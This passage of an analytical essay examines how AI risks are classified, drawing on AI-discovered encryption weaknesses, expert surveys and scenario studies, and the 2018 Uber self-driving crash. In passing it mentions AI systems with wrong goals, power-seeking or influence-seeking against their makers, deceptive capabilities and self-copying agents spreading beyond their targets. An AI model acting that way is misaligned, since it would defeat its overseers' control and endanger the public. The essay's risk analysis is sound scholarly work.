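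The findings can unsettle relations between states even if nobody ever builds a working attack. Diplomats who suspect that a rival can read their messages may write less frankly or stop using a channel, including in a crisis, when two governments badly need to reassure each other. A flaw in shared encryption could also expose a whole submarine fleet at once. There is no public sign that the findings affect nuclear communications, and none of the methods that the NSA told operators to remove is approved for US national security systems.

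### Who knew first

Spy agencies used to be well ahead of companies in cryptography. British government mathematicians worked out the main ideas behind public-key encryption by the early 1970s, before university researchers did, and the government kept the work secret until 1997. In 2026 companies appear to have found the weaknesses and told the government, although the NSA may have already known about them and is unlikely to say if it did.

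Even close allies learned of the findings from the US. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre heard about them from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid, but left it to the NSA to say who had made it. Most other governments have had to act on a public warning that they can't check.

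That leaves them dependent on a state that may have an interest in reading their messages. UNN's *Європу непокоїть можливий контроль США над шифруванням через ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Politico, describes European experts' fear of depending on American intelligence. They can have this fear without believing that the US is using the weaknesses against Europe, because they have no way to rule it out.

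### Should the research slow down?

VandeHei reports that the US administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) writes that the NSA disputed reports on 8 December that it had made such a request.

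In their joint statement, which doesn't mention a pause, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who supports caution about publishing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies also have a commercial interest in continuing the research. These interests are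 a reason to look for other evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

The best evidence for her second point is that two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a rival with similar models could too. The timing may also favour research. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there was no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its encryption. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems on which encryption depends, including the new ones. The attack published in November lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in one family of these problems, but it is far from practical.

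The officials' fear of theft is a serious objection, because finished research can be copied much faster than it can be repeated. If a rival laboratory would need a year to develop an attack but could steal one within three months, a pause that left nothing to steal would delay it by nine months. That would help companies that can switch quickly, but nine months is short compared with the US government's own deadlines.

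Research is easiest to justify before anyone has found a weakness, because defenders can't replace a method they don't know is unsafe. Once they know, developing the weakness into a complete attack helps them less and gives a thief more to steal. Defenders could still learn from it how much time they have to replace the method, which matters to a hospital or a small country that can't afford to replace everything at once.

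## Do scenario studies and expert surveys find two groups?

The division of AI risks into direct threats and structural harms rests mostly on analysts' judgement. Researchers could test it by asking experts to rate many risks or scenarios and checking whether the ratings fall into the same two groups. Three studies come close to such a test, and none found a clear division. In a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts, cyberattacks rank high over the next two years, while the harms of AI rank high only over the next ten. This somewhat supports the idea that direct threats come first. But a panel of AI specialists thought concentrated power was almost as likely as weapons and cyberattacks to cause extreme harm by 2030. In the oldest study, a clustering algorithm grouped AI scenarios by impact and likelihood instead of by cause.

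### Clustering AI scenarios by algorithm

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, examined how advanced AI might develop and what dangers each path would bring. They adapted general morphological analysis, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed for problems with many parts that are hard to measure. An analyst splits a problem into dimensions, lists a few possible conditions for each, and forms scenarios by combining one condition from every dimension. For example, if the dimensions were the speed of AI progress (slow, moderate or fast) and control of the technology (one laboratory, several companies or everyone), there would be nine scenarios, including fast progress with one laboratory in control of the technology.

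Kilian and colleagues used 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, competition between developers, technical safety and international governance. The possible conditions on each dimension combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, too many to assess individually, so they asked experts to rate each condition separately for likelihood and for impact on society and security. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge.

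The researchers then paired the conditions and averaged their scores. In their example, they paired artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans in every field) with a "competitive takeoff", in which governments and companies race to build advanced AI. The first scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and the second scored 0.50 and 0.55.

- **Impact of the pair:** (0.74 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.62
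- **Likelihood of the pair:** (0.51 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.53

The averaged likelihood is hard to interpret because the scores don't behave like probabilities. For the arrival of advanced AI, respondents gave "under 20 years" 42%, "20 to 40 years" 66% and "over 40 years" 43%, which add up to 151% even though only one of them can be right. It makes more sense to read the scores as ratings of how plausible each condition seemed. Even if they were probabilities, averaging them would not give the probability of both conditions occurring together. That could be no higher than 0.51, the score of the less likely condition, and would be 0.51 × 0.55, or 0.28, if the two were independent.

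After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 left. They sorted these with k-means, a common clustering algorithm. Each pair becomes a point on a graph, with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other, and the analyst chooses the number of clusters. The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. Place one centre for each cluster among the points.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
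3. Move each centre to the average position of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Kilian and colleagues settled on four clusters and wrote a scenario for each.

| Scenario | What happens | Main risk | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward and AI progresses slowly | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | Over 40 years |
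| Accelerating Change | Technology giants gain power faster than institutions can adapt | Structural risk | 20 to 40 years |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many AI systems interact and adapt across networks | AI systems with the wrong goals | 20 to 40 years |
| Emergence | A sudden breakthrough takes place in a secretive programme during an arms race | System failures and power-seeking AI | Under 20 years |

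Impact rises overall from the first scenario to the last. Direct threats therefore appear at both ends of the scale, with cyberattacks in the mildest scenario and system failures in the most damaging. Structural risk is in between.

This is not evidence against the two groups, because the algorithm had no information about causes. If a cyberattack and a monopoly had the same impact and likelihood, they would be the same point on the graph. K-means also produces as many clusters as the analyst requests, so if Kilian and colleagues had requested two, it would have divided the pairs into two clusters even if there were no natural gap.

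Another part of the study used an algorithm to determine the number of groups. The researchers linked conditions whose scores were correlated, and the algorithm merged conditions into groups as long as each merger left more links inside the groups than chance would produce. It found two groups, one that included fast progress, centralized control, weak governance, an arms race and AI systems that seek influence, and another that included slower progress, wider access, cooperation and strong governance.

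These communities look more like a dangerous future and a safer one than like direct threats and structural harms. The first community includes both an arms race, which is a structural pressure, and an AI system that seeks influence against its makers' wishes, which is a kind of accident. The result also shows only that the ratings moved together, possibly because respondents who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others.

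### What the scenario dates mean

The dates in the table show when advanced AI arrives, not when harm begins. The scenario dominated by cyberattacks has the latest date, but its attacks happen before advanced AI arrives, so the late date does not mean that cyberattacks are the most distant danger.

Progress since 2022 has also made the timelines outdated. The survey described advanced AI as able to do most human cognitive tasks, and "20 to 40 years" was by far the highest-rated timeline for its arrival. Four years later, AI models were breaking into a carefully secured test network without help. Arrival after 2062, as in the first scenario, now looks implausible.

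The paper's numbers don't quite match. It usually gives the number of conditions as 47 but sometimes as 42, and the factors that multiply to 15,116,544 (four 4s and ten 3s) sum to 46. The appendix lists 49 conditions under 15 headings. Its later time options are 20 to 50 years and more than 50 years, and it describes the second as development before 2040, apparently by mistake.

The researchers probably formed the clusters from the 49 conditions in the appendix rather than the list of 47. They reported 1,120 pairs, but 47 conditions can form at most 1,081. The 49 conditions form 1,176 pairs, or 1,119 without pairs under the same heading. This discrepancy would make the clusters difficult for anyone else to reproduce, but they would still form a scale of impact rather than a division between direct and structural risk.

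### Two years against ten

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) provides the strongest survey evidence for an order in time. In August and September 2025, the Forum asked people in business, government, universities and civil society about 33 global risks, from inflation to extreme weather. Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, first over two years and then over ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score.

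"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th on the two-year horizon and 5th on the ten-year horizon, the largest climb of any risk. Cyber insecurity ranked 6th on the two-year horizon, and the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) ranks it 8th on the ten-year horizon. The table compares these with some other risks that AI could affect.

| Risk | Top risk for 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
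|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Inequality | 10th | 7th | 7th |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | Outside top 10 | 13th | 14th |
| Disruptions to critical infrastructure | Outside top 10 | 22nd | 23rd |

AI ranked 8th for 2026 but only 30th for a two-year period that includes most of 2026, because the rankings come from different questions. For 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's description of its method, each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. AI came 8th with only 4% of the choices, or about 52 of 1,302 people. An even split among all 33 risks would have given each about 3%.

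A small, worried minority can therefore push a risk up the first ranking without much effect on the second. If four people in a hundred choose AI as the top risk and rate its severity 7, while the other 96 rate it 3, its average severity is 3.16. A risk that everyone rates 4 but nobody chooses as the top risk would finish below AI in the first ranking and above it in the second.

Cyber insecurity fell from 6th to 8th in the rankings because other risks, including AI, overtook it, even though respondents didn't expect it to become less severe. The only risk they expected to become less severe was geoeconomic confrontation, which means the use of tools such as tariffs and sanctions against rival countries. The rankings thus support the view that cyberattacks are serious now and will remain so, while other harms from AI will become comparably serious later.

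### What the Forum counts as AI

The World Economic Forum's AI category includes both structural harms and direct threats. The report's chapter on how the AI risk could develop covers unemployment and a loss of purpose among people whose work AI has taken over. It also covers military systems that mistake a missile test for an attack, and small groups that use AI to design biological weapons. If respondents had these military systems and biological weapons in mind when they scored AI so highly over ten years, the climb to 5th would suggest that they expect some direct threats to come late.

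Cyber insecurity is an equally loose match for direct threats from AI, since it includes attacks carried out without AI. The critical infrastructure category might also capture direct threats, because many attacks on cyber-physical systems would disrupt that infrastructure. It ranked 22nd over two years, far below cyber insecurity.

The Forum also listed some structural harms separately. Inequality ranked 7th over both periods, and unemployment slipped from 13th to 14th. If respondents thought of structural harms in general as distant, both should have risen. But both have many causes besides AI, so their ranks can't show when respondents expected AI to make them worse.

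The Forum suggests two reasons for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may have thought AI's harms were still relatively distant, or they may have counted them under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. Someone worried about fake election videos could reasonably score misinformation high and AI low, which would make AI look less urgent than respondents thought it was. But respondents could have done the same in the ten-year question, so counting harms under other risks doesn't explain AI's higher rank there unless they also expected new harms that fit no other category.

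Opinions about the near future also differed between groups. The Forum separately surveyed business executives about risks to their own countries over the next two years, and they ranked AI first in three countries and among the top five in 20. A global average rank of 30th can therefore include countries where people already see AI as one of the most pressing dangers.

### Asking specialists about one five-year period

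The Forum's respondents compared AI with wars, floods and recessions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked 272 AI experts to compare 24 AI risks with each other. The researchers, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, took the risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

They used the Delphi method, which gathers expert opinion over several rounds without bringing the experts face to face. In September 2025 the panellists gave their ratings and could explain them in writing. In October, and again in November, they saw how the others had answered, along with the anonymous explanations, and could revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the explanations can clear up disagreements that come from a misunderstood definition. The method doesn't force a consensus, and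 a panel can still agree on something false.

For each risk they knew about, the panellists estimated how much harm it would cause in the five years to September 2030. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A panellist who gave 15 points to "catastrophic", for example, would be estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues define catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in other areas, such as a global collapse of democracy. The table gives the panel's average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity. "Business as usual" means that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" means that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those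 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could lead to mass harm through misuse, misaligned AI or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks are the clearest direct threat in the table, and power centralization is the clearest structural harm. The two differ by only three percentage points, and their intervals overlap from 15.1% to 24.8%.

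The intervals show how much the average might have changed if different but similar experts had been selected. A rough calculation from their widths suggests that the average ratings of the two risks would have to differ by about nine points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This calculation treats the two groups of raters as independent, although some people probably rated both risks. The panel may still consider weapons and cyberattacks slightly more dangerous, but the study can't establish that.

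Saeri and colleagues also asked a simpler question of all the experts, including those without special knowledge of a particular risk: which risks, up to three, concerned them most over the same period? The result was similar. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralization second with 23.5%, a difference of about nine people on a panel of 272.

### When is a catastrophe as bad as another?

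The comparison depends on whether the thresholds for different kinds of harm are equally high, which Saeri and colleagues doubt. They list "authoritarian lock-in", a permanent loss of political freedom, at the same level as a million deaths, but say its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths.

If so, the experts may have applied a stricter standard to power centralization than to weapons. An AI-aided attack that killed two million people would count as catastrophic, while an authoritarian takeover of a single country would count only as "severe". The panel's 18% could then represent a larger expected loss than its 21%. But the experts may also have considered financial losses when judging power centralization, and a $100 billion loss is much easier to reach than a global collapse of democracy.

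The financial threshold is low compared with the one for deaths. US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they weigh a rule's costs and benefits. At that rate, preventing a million deaths would be worth more than $10 trillion, at least a hundred times the financial threshold. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. Sixteen thefts of that size would reach the financial threshold of about $100 billion, but nobody would consider them as bad as a million deaths.

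Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after testers pointed out that some risks already caused more damage than that each year. The level below still stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level.

Another problem could have made direct threats look worse. The researchers acknowledge that it may be easier to imagine an attack crossing one of the thresholds than a gradual social change doing so. A cyberattack that causes $100 billion of damage has a clear date and cost, while lower wages and weaker unions could cost people as much over five years without anyone being able to say when the catastrophe occurred. Since this bias and the stricter standard for political harm would have opposite effects, it is hard to say which risk would rank higher on a better scale.

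### Would mitigation affect the two groups differently?

The panel estimated that pragmatic mitigations would reduce structural harms about as much as direct threats, or more. Mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophic harm by about two-fifths for weapons and cyberattacks, which are direct threats, and by about the same for power centralization, which is structural. The estimate fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to race each other, which is also structural.

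Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations. Two are mainly direct threats (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks). The other three are power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. One panellist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that such risks may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on AI models.

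Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so it is unclear which measures the experts had in mind. One expert could have imagined stricter security tests and another a tax on AI companies. A risk with a higher starting estimate can also fall further. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about which group of risks would be easier to reduce, and they do not cover the cost of reducing them.

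### Who would suffer and who should act

The panel separated the two groups more clearly when it judged who was vulnerable. It rated the companies that supply computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable to most AI risks. The main exceptions were environmental harm and three direct threats: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and security flaws in AI systems. A data centre can be hacked or sabotaged, but its owner may well profit if AI replaces office workers or concentrates wealth.

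Hotels, restaurants and farms show the reverse. The experts considered them less vulnerable overall because they use less AI, but they could still suffer from its broader economic effects. Structural changes can harm a business even if it has no AI system that could be attacked or fail. A hotel, for example, can lose guests if enough people in the region lose their jobs.

The panel's ratings of responsibility did not divide the risks in the same way. For nearly all 24 risks, the panel gave high responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee it. This seems to conflict with the idea that nobody is clearly responsible for a structural harm. But the experts rated broad categories of organisation. They rated "governments", for example, without specifying whether a competition authority or a labour ministry should act. Each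 rating also combined whether an organisation ought to act, whether it can, and how far it contributes to the harm.

### How far to trust the panel

The panel's percentages summarise opinions, not measured frequencies. People who specialise in a danger may overestimate it, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Almost 80% of the panellists who gave their region were from North America or Europe, and very few worked in government or at leading AI companies.

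The panel for each risk was also smaller than the total of 272. Only 84 experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and 80 of power centralization. Experts on cybersecurity and political economy may put numbers on their worries differently, which makes comparisons between their risks less reliable.

Adding the risks together would be a more serious mistake. Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for the combined chance, and they warn against inferring that it is high. The categories also overlap. A biological weapon made with a model's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and the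 category for weapons and cyberattacks.

These problems affect the size of the estimates more than the comparison between the groups. If everyone on the panel had exaggerated by the same factor, the estimates for weapons and cyberattacks would still be close to the estimate for power centralization. The comparison would change only if experts on one risk had exaggerated much more than experts on the other. That is possible, but the study can't test it.

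### Can both surveys be right?

The Forum's rankings suggest that cyberattacks come before most other harms from AI, whereas the Delphi panel gave direct and structural harms similar chances over the same five years. These results are compatible because a five-year probability doesn't show when in those years a harm is expected. For example, a direct threat could have a 4.6% chance of causing catastrophe each year, or about 21% over five years, while a structural harm had no chance for four years and an 18% chance in the fifth. The Delphi figures would be the same, even though the first danger started immediately and the second in 2030.

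The surveys also measured different things. AI can rank 30th of 33 global risks even if respondents consider it very dangerous, because they think wars and economic conflict are worse. The Delphi panel compared AI risks only with each other, so its figures don't show where any of them would rank on the Forum's list.

Neither survey tested the full claim that direct threats from AI come soon and structural harms come later. The Forum asked about two periods but put both kinds of harm in its AI category, while Saeri and colleagues asked about the harms separately over only one period. A better test would be to ask the same experts about the same AI risks over two, five and ten years, using thresholds of harm that they had already agreed were equally bad.

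## Is structural risk a separate kind of risk or a cause of the others?

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a human operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recall that commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but they argue that competition and career worries mattered too. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

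If pressure like this helps cause many accidents and much misuse, structural risk is a cause of other risks and not a separate kind. "Structural" can still describe a group of harms, such as lost bargaining power, but only if the group is defined by its outcomes.

### The last six seconds

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote nine months before the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation, which complicates their account. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline, counting back from the impact:

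- **5.6 seconds:** The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds:** The software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".
- **1.2 seconds:** The software predicted a collision and began a built-in one-second delay before any hard braking.
- **0.2 seconds:** The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned to slow the car gradually.
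- **0.02 seconds:** The operator began to steer away. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The commentators were therefore partly right about the vision software. It detected Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

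Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But when the preliminary findings came out, MIT Technology Review noted that they didn't address whether braking 1.3 seconds before impact would have been enough.

A rough calculation suggests that Uber's system predicted the collision too late to stop the car within the braking limit that Uber had set. The car was then travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact, and needed about 27 metres to stop within that limit. Even with the hardest braking the road allowed and no delay in applying the brakes, it would have needed about 21 metres.

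But Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its system avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. Still, a British testing organisation recreated the crash with a dummy and found that the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

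### Was Uber under pressure?

The NTSB gives technical reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic braking. Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the car had no rule for handling braking commands from both systems at once. Uber delayed its own system's hard braking because it worried about false alarms. The investigators don't mention competitors or careers.

Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that Uber's cars struggled to meet a goal of 13 miles between interventions by the human driver. Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles between interventions in California, and General Motors 1,200. Uber employees were also anxious to impress the chief executive on a test ride planned for April 2018. According to an article reposted by HITB, a document from November 2017 encouraged engineers to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride. Two days later, an email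 announced that the cars would no longer carry out emergency manoeuvres automatically.

Both explanations could be true, because a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it and makes the ride unpleasant for a visiting executive. The timing of the email suggests that ride comfort mattered, but doesn't prove it. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together. The technical problem was therefore real but solvable, and Uber had chosen to test on public roads without solving it.

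The NTSB's best evidence of pressure is a change in how Uber staffed its test cars. The cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show and spent about a third of the journey looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

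### Accident, misuse or neither?

The death only partly fits the usual definition of an accident. Uber didn't intend its software to mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle. But the software delayed braking because its designers had programmed it to, so the delay wasn't a malfunction. The crash wasn't misuse either, since nobody meant to hurt anyone.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement in the accident report that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. Uber had foreseen part of the danger. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but the software it was testing wasn't designed to expect them.

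Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether changing one person's behaviour would have reduced the risk. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have prevented this death. But replacing one operator would have made little difference to the chance that some Uber car would eventually kill someone. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, even though it seldom checked, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails.

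### A perspective instead of a category

Some writers treat structural risk as a third kind of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for example, lists "accident, misuse, and structural risks". Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, prefer to treat structure as a perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe originally proposed. Analysts who take this perspective look for the incentives that push even competent, well-meaning people towards harmful choices.

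Because an analyst can ask this about any risk, Clarke and Whittlestone think it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They suggest asking how much a particular risk would fall if incentives changed, compared with other ways of reducing it. They also describe two categories that the perspective brings out:

- **AI risks with structural causes.** Existing incentives lead people to build or release AI unsafely. The Uber crash is one example, although Clarke and Whittlestone mistakenly call the victim a passenger. Another is a research team that publishes a language model to build its reputation, after which someone uses the model to spread misinformation.
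- **"Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI.** AI changes the incentives, and the harm itself may not involve AI at all. For example, AI makes surveillance systems more worthwhile to build, which erodes privacy.

Clarke and Whittlestone say that both categories overlap with accidents and misuse. The Uber crash is partly an accident because the engineers were somewhat incompetent, and the misinformation is partly misuse because someone meant to deceive. A monopoly that forms because AI favours large companies requires neither incompetence nor malice. Clarke and Whittlestone say one could reserve "structural risk" for cases where structural causes are especially important, but warn that its boundaries would be vague.

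### Dangers that people knowingly accept

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing risks into accidents and misuse at all. He is mainly concerned with existential risks, most of which he considers structural, like climate change. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some chance of it in return for a large personal benefit. In his view, calling this "misuse" makes those people sound like villains, and calling it an "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable.

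Uber's fatal self-driving car crash illustrates Krueger's point, though his post doesn't discuss it. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reports that a manager in the self-driving unit sent executives an 890-word email about safety days before the crash. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, describes a leaked email that warned top management about frequent accidents involving the cars.

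In the comments on Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people can call something an "accident" and still assign plenty of blame. They call the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that if people think of AI disasters as accidents, they will just ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that reward carelessness.

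The Boeing crashes fit both men's arguments. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that the same structural mechanisms preceded these crashes, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and are now at work in the organizations that build AI. This doesn't excuse Boeing, because a manager who removes a safeguard to save money is still making a choice, even when responding to an incentive.

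Blame can fall on whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company in 2019, but the car's safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended a narrower use of the words "accident" and "misuse". He finds it useful to distinguish disasters that the people who switched on the AI wanted from those they didn't, because newcomers often assume that an AI catastrophe would need a villain. But he agreed that the two words are a poor pair of categories for existential risk. If two countries' AI systems killed everyone in the course of a war, he wouldn't necessarily call it an accident or misuse.

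The law has more than two options. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five:

- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the harm was a known side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew there was a chance of harm.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

Continuing the tests looks closer to recklessness if Uber's executives read and understood the warning, though negligence may fit better if they never read it. This scale fills the gap between accident and misuse that Krueger complains about, but it only describes what people knew or wanted. It doesn't explain why several companies might take the same risk.

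### Do the categories help?

In another comment on the post, a co-author, evidently Clarke, doubted that the categories were needed. He argued that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk structural if it is "mostly" about incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

In the Uber case, an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death, and so could Volvo's braking system. Uber's simulation of its later software suggests that better software would have prevented it too. If each factor's share of the blame is the chance that fixing it would have saved Herzberg, the shares add up to far more than 100%, so this kind of calculation can't show that the crash was mostly due to any one of them.

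### Tracing a feedback loop

Kyle Kilian, who led the 2022 scenario study, keeps the idea of structural risk but widens it. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three categories:

- **Antecedent structural causes** exist before the AI system does its damage. For instance, competition leads a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology. For instance, a model makes it easier to design a biological weapon.
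- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles in which each step makes the next one worse, such as the race between AI companies and between states.

The first two roughly match Clarke and Whittlestone's categories. The third is new, and it makes the other two harder to separate. Kilian admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction leads to more. One of his examples, about disinformation, runs as follows:

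1. People already distrust what they read, and AI makes false content cheap to produce.
2. Hostile groups respond by running more disinformation campaigns.
3. Trust in information falls further.
4. Governments overreact, for example by using AI to spread messages of their own.
5. These messages damage trust again, which makes the next hostile campaign more attractive.

Kilian adds that this could end in an accident. Under pressure to respond quickly, a government might deploy AI agents that it hasn't tested properly, and an agent that can copy itself might spread far beyond its target, as the computer worm NotPetya did without AI in 2017. The example therefore includes misuse at step 2, a structural harm at step 3 and a possible accident at the end. An analyst who started at a different step could put the whole sequence in a different group.

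A feedback loop can level off on its own. If each hostile campaign provokes 0.5 more on average, one campaign leads to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 campaigns, including the first. If each provokes 0.9 more, the total is 10. If each provokes one or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it.

Kilian's diagram of the loop shows which factors increase or reduce others, but not by how much, so it can't show whether the real loop fades or keeps growing. It can still help someone decide where to act. In the 0.9 case, halving the strength of any one link cuts the figure to 0.45 and the total from 10 campaigns to fewer than 2. A government could do that by restraining its own response, even if it couldn't catch the people behind the first campaign.

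Kilian concludes that structural risks, accidents and misuse "can ultimately be clustered under the same umbrella". He also proposes an index of structural risk that would track things like how fast AI spreads and how much people depend on it. The index would measure the forces that he thinks drive many risks, not any particular risk. This fits the view that structure is a cause of other risks better than the view that it is a separate kind of risk.

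### Structural causes and structural outcomes

Incentives contribute to some risks more than others. They probably explain more about Uber's test programme than about a lone attacker with a grudge. But if nearly every risk has some structural causes, the presence of such causes can't distinguish one group of risks from the rest.

A group defined by outcomes can survive this objection. The table separates the two meanings of "structural", using cases that are reasonably clear.

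| | Outcome: harm to particular people or property | Outcome: a change in bargaining power or institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause: mainly one person's or group's choice** | A criminal uses a cloned voice to empty a bank account | A general uses AI-controlled drones to seize power |
| **Cause: mainly incentives that many people share** | Competing developers test unsafe cars on public roads | Employers hire fewer trainees because AI can do their work |

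Sorting risks by cause groups the unsafe cars with the missing trainee jobs, while sorting by outcome groups them with the bank fraud. People who disagree about whether a risk is structural may mean different things by the word.

The cars and the trainee jobs also differ in how AI is involved. In Tempe, an existing market influenced how people built and tested an AI system, whereas AI changes the market for trainees. Zwetsloot and Dafoe separated these two directions from the start, but using the single label "structural risk" for both obscures the difference.

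The boundaries between outcomes are also unclear. A driverless car crash that killed one person could reshape an industry if enough people stopped trusting the cars afterward. But an analyst can at least describe the harm without first deciding which of its many causes mattered most.

### What each view would fix

"Structural" can also describe where to intervene. The next table applies each view to the Uber crash. Krueger and Kilian don't analyse the case, so the rows for their views extend their arguments to it.

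| View of the crash | Remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
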